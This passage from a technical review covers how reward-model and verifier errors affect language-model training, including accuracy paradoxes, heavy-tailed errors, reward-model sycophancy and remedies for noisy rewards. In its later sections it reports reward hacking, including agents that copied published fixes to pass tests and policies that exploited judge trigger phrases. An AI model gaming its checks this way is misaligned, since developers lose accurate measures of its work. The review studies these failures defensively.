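None of these experiments compares equal amounts of bias and inconsistency from human raters in training a language model. Gao and colleagues matched the error rates but did not test bias. The experiment on cognitive biases had no matching run with random errors, and at a rate of 75% such a run would have shown little. Li and colleagues tested both patterned and uniform errors, but on simulated bodies, not language models. The view that biased ratings do more harm therefore rests on the averaging calculation and on experiments with flawed verifiers.

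A direct test would start with comparisons that experts have checked. Researchers would reverse 30% of the labels at random in one copy of the data. In a second copy, they would reverse the same number, but only for pairs in which the worse answer is longer. They would then train a reward model and a policy on each copy and have people who don't share the bias toward longer answers judge the results. To learn about real raters, they would also need to measure how many mistakes raters have in common, which requires several ratings per pair and a trusted label to compare them with.

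Anyone comparing the two kinds of error would also have to decide what counts as an equal amount of each. Two datasets can have the same share of wrong labels but very different errors in the average score, since only scattered mistakes cancel out. The result would also depend on the number of labels. With few, inconsistency could do more harm, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues' translation models, but with many, bias would matter more.

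Even the random errors would not stay random throughout such a test. In the experiments with flipped verifier rewards, the researchers drew new errors at every step, whereas developers usually collect human comparisons once and train a reward model on them. If long answers win a few comparisons by mistake, the reward model may learn to favor length. It would then give every long answer the same undeserved bonus, which the policy could exploit just as it would exploit a real bias among the raters.

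## Is a more accurate reward model a better teacher?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of output pairs it ranks in the same order as people do. Accuracy reflects how many pairs the model misranks, but not how large the errors are or which policy the model will train.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to fit a reward model to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

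probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If people choose A over B 70% of the time, the best-fitting score for A is 0.85 higher than the score for B. Developers then measure accuracy on comparisons the reward model has not seen. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) write in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that this measure is popular because it needs only preference labels and no access to the true reward.

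Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. They took reward models from different points in training, with accuracies from 44% to 77%, and used them to train T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. The result held for relevance, factuality and completeness. The researchers suspected overfitting. They also noticed that, for relevance, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more varied rewards than the most accurate one.

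This evidence is fairly weak. All the questions came from one dataset, and the final judges were reward models with accuracies of only 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best ones used in training. But the observation about varied rewards fits a theory that appeared the next year.

### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues ask how long training takes to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. They prove that the time is at least proportional to

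(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is the spread of scores across the outputs that the initial policy is likely to write. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score, and accuracy does not appear in it. When the policy's likely outputs all score nearly the same, the gradient is close to zero, and the proof shows that it can't grow quickly either.

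Suppose a policy gives only two outputs to a prompt, one good and one bad, each half of the time. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both are 100% accurate, but the reward variance is 0.0001 with the first and 0.16 with the second. In plain policy-gradient training, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the log-odds of the good output grow in proportion to the difference between the scores. Training with the first reward model therefore takes 40 times as long to raise the good output's probability from 50% to 90%.

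With a KL penalty, the first reward model would also lead to a worse final policy. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the final policy produces the good output 55% of the time with the first reward model and more than 99.9% of the time with the second.

With three outputs, a less accurate reward model can train the policy faster. Suppose the outputs are good, poor and terrible. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 rank all three correctly, while scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 misrank one of the three pairs but push the policy toward the good output much harder. Razin and colleagues prove an extreme case, in which a reward model that misranks almost every pair trains the policy faster than a perfectly accurate one, by any margin, because it scores one good output far above everything else.

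GRPO would remove the difference in the two-output example, because dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1 in both cases. But it would also magnify small scoring errors. Multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same drawback, and it did not change the results in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues.

### The test with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the scores of a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on preferences that followed those scores. Some of the training pairs came from the policy's own outputs and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' outputs. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. They trained the policy, Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's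 reward with the average reward of the others in its group.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from the policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from the policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
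| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward.

After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The researchers had deliberately included an accurate reward model with little variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rise together, so we can't tell from those five which of the two helped. The squeezed reward is the better evidence because it differs from the true reward only in the distances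 between scores.

The advantage of high variance also fades with longer training. When the reward model was imperfect, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited the model's errors. A high-variance reward model may therefore work better for a short run, while an accurate one may work better for a long run.

Razin and colleagues then trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance with every policy, and training with it raised the model's own score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise correspondingly. Developers who skip training and pick the highest-scoring of several outputs don't have to trade accuracy against variance, because only the ranking of the outputs matters. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always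 their best choice.

### Errors that help

Shang and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, go further and show that a wrong score can speed up learning. They sort errors by which outputs gain probability as a result. In their simplified model, every output has an adjustable number called a logit, and raising it makes the output more probable:

rate of change of an output's logit = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

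Many reward errors have almost no effect. If a bad output gets a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, the policy moves away from it anyway. An error on an output that the policy almost never produces also changes little, because the error's effect is multiplied by the output's probability. However, this second guarantee weakens quickly as training goes on. With output feature vectors of length one, an output's starting probability must be about 22,000 times smaller for each additional unit of training time (learning rate times steps) to count as negligible. A rare output that triggers a reward error can therefore still become more common in a long run.

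The helpful error is a score that is too low for a mediocre output. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and a large number of bad outputs with a reward of −1 share the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the best output rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and that of the mediocre output at 0.20 × 1.42, or 0.284. The mediocre output's logit rises so much faster that the best output at first loses probability. Once the policy writes the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best output's reward is then only 0.2 above the average, and its logit rises at a rate of 0.2 times its tiny probability, so training nearly stops.

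If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the average reward starts at −0.98. Only the best output lies above that average, so it gains probability from the first step. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best output's starting probability shrinks. But the proof guarantees only a modest relative saving. When the best output starts at one in a million, the bounds on the time needed with and without the error differ by a factor of about three, ignoring constants.

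A reward error can also be harmful if it gives a middling score to a bad output that is common at the start of training. The policy can stall on that output even though the best output still scores higher. This differs from ordinary reward hacking, where the bad output gets the top score.

These calculations treat every output separately, but in a language model, similar outputs share parameters. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre output need not keep the policy from learning the best one if the two are similar. They tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When each instruction followed earned half the reward, the policy sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding only responses that followed both instructions could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start,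 both rewards tended to work well, and in some other cases partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed. Whether partial credit is a harmful error therefore depends on what the policy can already do.

### When a few errors are enormous

A reward model's scores often have no fixed upper limit, so a single error can be very large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what this does to training with a KL penalty. They write the score as true quality plus an error and ask how fast extreme errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if, for every positive number *t*,

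*e*^(*tx*) × probability that the error exceeds *x* → infinity as *x* grows

Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. For example, errors that exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³ are heavy-tailed, while normally distributed errors are light-tailed.

The tail determines how much a policy has to change to get a high average score. If a policy's outputs have a tiny probability of scoring above some high threshold, raising that probability to 10 ÷ threshold increases the average score by at least 10. The table shows the resulting KL divergence from the original policy, which is the quantity being penalized.

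| Threshold | New share of outputs above it | KL divergence if the tail is 1 ÷ *x*³ | KL divergence if the tail is *e*^−*x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score takes a smaller and smaller change from the original distribution. In the last row, 99.9% of the outputs come from that distribution, and the rest have huge scores because the reward model makes huge errors on them. True quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but don't show that training will find them.

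If a reward model's errors are light-tailed, a policy can't raise its score much without a substantial KL divergence from the original model. If the errors are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as developers relax the KL penalty.

Reward errors are independent of quality only if their whole distribution, including their spread, is the same at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which errors average zero at every level but their spread varies. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores outputs perfectly if their quality lies outside the range from −1 to 1, and adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the others. About one output in 800 scores above 6, and nearly all of these are ordinary outputs with large positive errors,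 since outputs with a true quality above 6 are over a million times rarer. Selecting for ever higher scores never raises the average quality above about 1. Once a reward model's scores are fixed, random errors with a larger spread for some outputs than for others can therefore misdirect a policy much as bias does.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with exceptionally high scores. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by about 0.02. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier shown that true quality fell when policies optimized a reward model's score too far. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on quality.

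In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO and made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the size of each one to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves every ranking, so the reward model's accuracy stays the same. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. The eighth power turns a reward of 2 into 256 but a reward of 0.5 into 0.004, so the collapse may come partly from the loss of useful differences between ordinary outputs.

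A yes-or-no verifier can't be wrong by more than 1, so heavy-tailed errors are a problem only for reward models and other graders with unbounded scores.

### The biases of current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench2 accuracy ranking. To test for length bias, they compared incorrect answers to school-level maths problems with concise correct answers of about 170 words and padded correct answers of about 480. The oldest reward model, based on DeBERTa, favored the padded answers. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and were more likely to rank a correct answer below an incorrect one when the correct answer was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

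All five reward models favored confident answers. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. To measure sycophancy, they had a simulated user suggest an answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Favors the user's answer when it is wrong | Favors the user's answer when it is right |
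|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

An ideal reward model would have 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The RewardBench2 leader, in the last row, favored the wrong answer almost a third of the time because the user had suggested it.

Scores also depended on which language model's style a text resembled. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each text was of one language model compared with several others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was weak (about 0.1), but for particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activations reduced the biases toward length and confidence. This method did not work for sycophancy, because it also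 removed agreement with users who were right.

These figures are for reward models, not the policies they train. But a policy can exploit a reward model's preference for confident wording on almost any prompt, and such wording is very easy to produce.

### Suppressing one bias can feed another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork-Llama reward model, but subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. They ran each penalty strength with four random seeds.

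| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became a less reliable indicator of whether it was right, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

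Lamparth and colleagues call this *bias substitution*. Hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it, and the reward model already scored hedged answers too low. This explains the rise in confidence well, but whether it explains the 15-point loss in accuracy is less clear. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and shorter answers may give the model less text in which to work out a fact. A run with the same penalty and a reward model without the confidence bias would help show whether the bias or the shorter answers lowered accuracy.

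Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of outputs would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the testers know the true reward of every output. Their proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set with four starting policies. The test results are identical, but one policy improves cleanly, one improves while picking up another bias, and two get worse. They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough about the trained policy to rule out substitution.

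### What decides the effect of an error

The effect of a reward error depends on how often the policy writes the misscored output and whether the wrong score puts it above or below the policy's average score. An error can help if it keeps the policy from moving toward a mediocre output. The error's size matters relative to the real differences between outputs, and a few enormous errors can outweigh thousands of small ones. An error linked to a general feature, such as confident wording, can also matter more once developers correct a different error.

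Shang and colleagues proposed harm-aware accuracy, a measure that ignores a misranked pair if the worse output still scores below the policy's average, because the policy is unlikely to move toward that output. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared the measure with the gain in true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

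*R-Align* (2026) tests reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts. The accuracy of the verdicts alone poorly predicted how well the trained policies performed. Scores on the HelpSteer3 benchmark predicted performance much better when they also reflected the quality of the reasons, with a correlation of 0.947. A reward model that prefers the better answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's length, is still counted as correct on that pair, but the policy can exploit the bad reason on other prompts.

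## Which remedies work against random error, and which against bias?

Developers can adjust the rewards to allow for a verifier's mistakes, or find and remove the mistakes. Adjusting takes little effort because it requires only the average error rates, but those averages fully describe the errors only when the errors are random. To counter bias, developers need better information about which outputs are correct.

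### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Under random errors, the expected reward is the false-positive rate plus J (1 minus both error rates) times the true reward. Solving for the true reward gives the *backward correction*:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of correct ones, so that J is 0.6. An observed reward of 1 becomes (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1 ÷ 0.6 = −0.17. Neither number is a possible true reward, but the averages are right:

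- for a correct output, 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−0.17) = 1
- for a wrong output, 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × (−0.17) = 0

In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) adapted this formula from work on classifiers trained with wrong labels. On five Atari games, the formula raised PPO's average score by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. Cai and colleagues later applied it to language models.

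The corrected rewards scatter more widely as J shrinks:

| False-positive and false-negative rates | J | An accepted output gets | A rejected output gets | Variance for a correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.17 | 0.58 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 |
| 49% and 49% | 0.02 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, for a simple learning algorithm, the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to 1 ÷ J². This upper limit is about 3 times as high at a J of 0.6 as at a J of 1, and 25 times as high at 0.2. The correction multiplies the signal and the scatter by the same factor, so the rewards are as informative as before, but the larger numbers can make training unstable.

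Cai and colleagues' *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate. Each accepted output gets a weight equal to that rate (0.3 in the example), and each rejected output gets that rate minus 1 (−0.7). The average weight is then 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 for a correct output and 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or −J, for a wrong one. Training makes wrong outputs less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

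These weights are the observed reward minus 0.7. Subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average update, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, so on average the forward correction moves the model in the same direction as the uncorrected reward. It does change how much individual updates vary and how they interact with clipping. When the verifier rejects every output in a group, the forward correction makes all of them less likely, whereas GRPO gets no training signal from the group.

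### Why normalization cancels the corrections

Correcting the rewards before computing GRPO advantages as usual has no effect. In a group of eight outputs of which the verifier accepts two, the corrected rewards are 1.5 for the accepted outputs and −0.17 for the rejected ones, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72. The advantages are therefore 1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. Subtracting the average removes any constant that the correction added, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any factor. The same happens to the forward weights.

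The corrections therefore have to come after group normalization or replace it. Cai and colleagues put the corrected numbers directly into the training objective and divide them only by a fixed or slowly changing scale.

Dr.GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the backward correction still has an effect. In the same group, the advantages grow from 0.75 and −0.25 to 1.25 and −0.42. If every prompt has the same error rates, the correction only divides every advantage by J. This gives the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty, which makes up for the accuracy lost to random errors under a fixed penalty. With an optimizer such as Adam, which largely ignores the overall size of the gradient, multiplying the penalty's weight by J would have nearly the same effect. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in learning rate.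 Without a KL penalty, as in Rad and colleagues' setup, the correction could do little besides change the learning rate.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of the standard deviation of the clean rewards. They compute the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the amount that the errors are expected to add. In small groups, the resulting variance estimate can be negative. With error rates of 20% and one accepted output out of eight, it is −0.10. The algorithm then substitutes a small positive constant, whose value determines the size of the update.

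### What the corrections gained

In experiments that randomly flipped rewards during Dr.GRPO training, El Mansouri and colleagues' correction raised final accuracy in all 16 settings, by 0.5 to 15.5 points, but it often recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the flips. At a J of 0.3, for example, Qwen3-4B regained 6.7 of the 27.4 points it had lost.

They also used real reward models, whose scores they turned into yes-or-no rewards. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems in GSM8K, about 1,494, and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training with Dr.GRPO.

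| Policy | Reward model | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 52.5% | 59.2% |

On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were only 1.5 and 0.1 points.

One comparison with ordinary GRPO by El Mansouri and colleagues shows how much two runs can differ by chance. They corrected the rewards and then divided by the usual standard deviation, which by their own argument is equivalent to making no correction. The score was 3.7 points below the uncorrected run with one reward model and 0.8 above it with the other. Chance is a likelier explanation for the lower score than theirs, which is that the correction needs the variance adjustment. The full correction's gains in the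 same experiment, 2.7 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that 3.7-point difference. The evidence for Dr.GRPO is stronger because the results are consistent across many settings.

Cai and colleagues tested both corrections with deliberately added errors, using a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Both recovered most of the loss on six maths tests. Training with uncorrected errors also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, whereas with either correction the score stayed within 0.3 points of the original. A weaker training signal alone should not cause so large a loss in another subject, so the uncorrected run may have been unstable. The corrected runs also omitted the usual normalization, and a run that omitted it without correcting the errors would help separate the two effects.

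When training with a real rule-based checker, Cai and colleagues estimated its false-negative rate by sending a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, and TinyV overturns 15 of the 60 rejections it rechecks. That suggests that 150 of the 600 rejected answers were correct, giving a false-negative rate of 150 ÷ (400 + 150), or 27%. The estimate assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes.

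Combining these rechecks with the forward correction raised the average scores of three models by 2.0 to 2.8 points over the checker alone. When the models had eight attempts per problem, the smallest, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, did not improve.

### Why the corrections fail against bias

Suppose the judge with error rates of 10% and 30% always accepts a certain opening phrase, and the policy learns to use it. Every output with the phrase now gets a corrected reward of 1.5, whether it is right or wrong, while correct outputs without it average 1. Before the correction, these rewards were 1 and 0.7, so the correction has increased the phrase's advantage from 0.3 to 0.5. The correction also makes the reward larger relative to the KL penalty, so the penalty does less to keep the policy from moving toward the phrase.

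Measuring the error rates again doesn't solve the problem. Once every output contains the phrase, the judge accepts everything, so J is zero and the formula divides by zero. The verdicts then contain no information about correctness for a correction to recover.

Cai and colleagues derive a general expression for the remaining bias, which depends on how strongly the verifier's mistakes are associated with features of the output that the policy can make more or less common. Where such an association exists, they recommend combining the correction with a better verifier. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can exploit.

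Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction directly on wrong answer keys. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with half of the keys wrong and gave the correction the true error rates, but it did no better overall than plain GRPO. On database queries with human annotation errors, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected data, and GPT-OSS-120B did clearly worse with the forward correction than without it.

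An average error rate can't correct for wrong answer keys because it doesn't identify which keys are wrong. If half of the keys are wrong, the average false-negative rate is about one half, so the forward correction gives each rejected answer −0.5 and each accepted answer 0.5. On every problem with a wrong key, the correction still makes the model less likely to give the correct answer.

### Alternating with an error-free verifier

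Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional error-free rewards could offset biased ones. They used a biased verifier for most training steps and an error-free one for the rest.

When the flawed verifier alone would have led to a plateau, using an error-free verifier at one step in ten mostly turned the plateau into a delay. With the trigger "python", which had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse a little. Using the error-free verifier every second step prevented the collapse.

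In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and the false-positive rate still rose to 1, but the policy also learned to solve the problem. The flawed verifier then accepted every output, so all advantages on the steps that used it were zero, and the policy learned only from the error-free steps.

This may also explain why a collapse needs more frequent intervention. If a policy solves only 2% of problems, just 8% of groups of four answers contain a correct one, so most steps with clean rewards have nothing to reinforce. The clean rewards must come before the policy has lost its ability.

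Their runs had 500 steps with 256 outputs per step. Making one step in ten clean requires 12,800 error-free verdicts, and making one in two clean requires 64,000. Getting that many is easy for arithmetic, but for medical answers or long programs it could cost more than the rest of training. Developers also can't tell in advance how often they need a clean step unless they know whether the verifier's weakness leads to a plateau or a collapse.

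### Repairing keys, tests and environments

The only remedy Gupta and Joshi found for wrong answer keys was to check the keys again. Zhu and Kang's corrections to the database items raised every model's score and required two people to work on each of 600 items.

Test suites are easier to repair because a few of them cause many of the errors. In the experiment with leaky programming tests, repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives that sampling had predicted. In another case that Gupta and Joshi review, an automatic procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60, running each repair in an isolated environment before accepting it. That case was an audit and did not involve training a model.

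When a model can use tools, the loophole may lie outside the tests. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model trained as an agent, describes agents that were supposed to repair software but instead found the published fix and copied it, so they passed the tests without solving the problem. Files left over from preparing a task can also reveal the solution. The developers cleaned up these environments, searched them for exploits before training and audited outputs throughout training. The search found many exploits that they had not seen during training and that their cleanup did not cover.

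Filtering the data used before reinforcement learning can also keep a model from exploiting its reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), fine-tuning on example solutions taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to exploit a loophole. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each detected exploit also let the true reward recover, even with unfiltered examples. However, the penalty requires a working detector throughout reinforcement learning, while filtering requires recognizing exploits only once, before training.

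### A second check on rejected answers

Rechecking rejected answers works against false negatives, whether they are random or tied to a format. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' TinyV added about 6% to the time per training step. Huang and colleagues' recheck with a judge added 25.7% to training time. Each method raised average scores by two to three points.

A second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it never removes a false positive and may add some. Suppose the first checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, so J is 0.90. A second checker then accepts eight in ten of the correct answers that the first rejected. J rises to 0.93 if the second checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers, but falls to 0.83 if it accepts 15%. The second checker's false-positive rate matters most, and nobody has reported it for TinyV. If the new false positives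 follow a pattern, the policy may learn to exploit them, as happened with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge.

A more accurate checker doesn't always help much. Gupta and Joshi cite one that classified fixed answers far better than a common rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### Retraining judges on their mistakes

Developers can search for outputs that a judge wrongly accepts and then train the judge to reject them. In the best test that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of false positives per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. But a new search still found outputs that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, and the experiment covered only one combination of policy and judge.

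In another study, researchers trained a judge on responses cut off early and labeled as wrong. Its acceptance rate for known empty answers fell to 0.1%, but the researchers measured this only on fixed outputs and didn't train a policy against the judge. Combining several judges hasn't been tested in training either. Like averaging over human raters, it can't remove shared mistakes. Nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were only about as useful as two independent ones.

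*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to search for exploits, which are outputs that an RLHF reward model overrates, and trains another to recognize them from the reward model's internal activations. The exploits spread between tasks, and a model trained to game code rewards also became more sycophantic. A detector trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

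### Which remedy for which error

The table separates errors that recur on particular prompts, such as wrong keys, from triggers that work on many prompts.

| Remedy | Random errors | Errors on particular prompts | Triggers that work on many prompts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward or forward correction | Recovers part or most of the loss | Forward correction failed on wrong keys | Untested; the trigger stays profitable | Estimating error rates |
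| Alternating with an error-free verifier | Untested | Untested | Prevents plateaus and, if frequent, collapse; the trigger remains | Error-free verdicts on 10% to 50% of steps |
| Repairing keys, tests and environments | No use if errors change at each check | Best evidence of all remedies | Closes only the loopholes found | Expert time, or automatic repair with checks |
| Second check on rejections | Reduces false negatives | Recovers rejected correct answers | Removes none and may add some | 6% to 26% more training time |
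| Retraining the judge | Untested | Untested | Prevented collapse in one setup; new triggers remain | Repeated searches for exploits |
| Penalizing detected exploits | Not applicable | Untested | True reward recovered in one testbed | A reliable detector |

None of these remedies has worked against all three kinds of error.

### What to measure before and during training

Before training, developers should sample the policy's own outputs, determine which are correct, and calculate the verifier's false-positive and false-negative rates separately. Outputs from another model, or artificially altered answers like El Mansouri and colleagues', may give different rates. If the verifier accepts 20 of 200 wrong outputs, its actual false-positive rate is probably between 7% and 15%. It also helps to calculate the rates for each type of problem, since the average can be good even if J is negative on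 a few problems.

A random sample of the policy's outputs will miss rare triggers. In Lyu and colleagues' control run, only 5 of 76,800 outputs were empty or formulaic answers of the kinds they studied. Developers should therefore also test the judge directly on empty answers, single symbols and stock opening phrases.

Developers need to compare the verifier's reward with the true reward during training. Plesner and colleagues did this with an error-free verifier on problems they had kept out of training. Lyu and colleagues had the policy answer 100 problems twice every ten steps, and counted the answers that the judge accepted but the answer key showed were wrong. They recorded an exploit when the share of answers exploiting one weakness rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check. The checks required 6,200 extra outputs over 300 steps, compared with 76,800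 for training. Egashira and colleagues needed no extra outputs because they scored the training outputs with an error-free verifier, which gives an unbiased estimate as long as each problem appears only once.

Without an answer key, people can check a sample of the outputs the verifier accepted. A sample of fifty is enough to notice a rise in the share of wrong outputs from 5% to 30%, but not from 5% to 10%. A stronger judge can check more outputs, but people should also review some of its verdicts, because Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy's outputs also fooled the judge that served as the standard. If the verifier's reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, more training with the same verifier is unlikely to help. The wrong outputs the verifier accepted are then the best guide to what needs repair.
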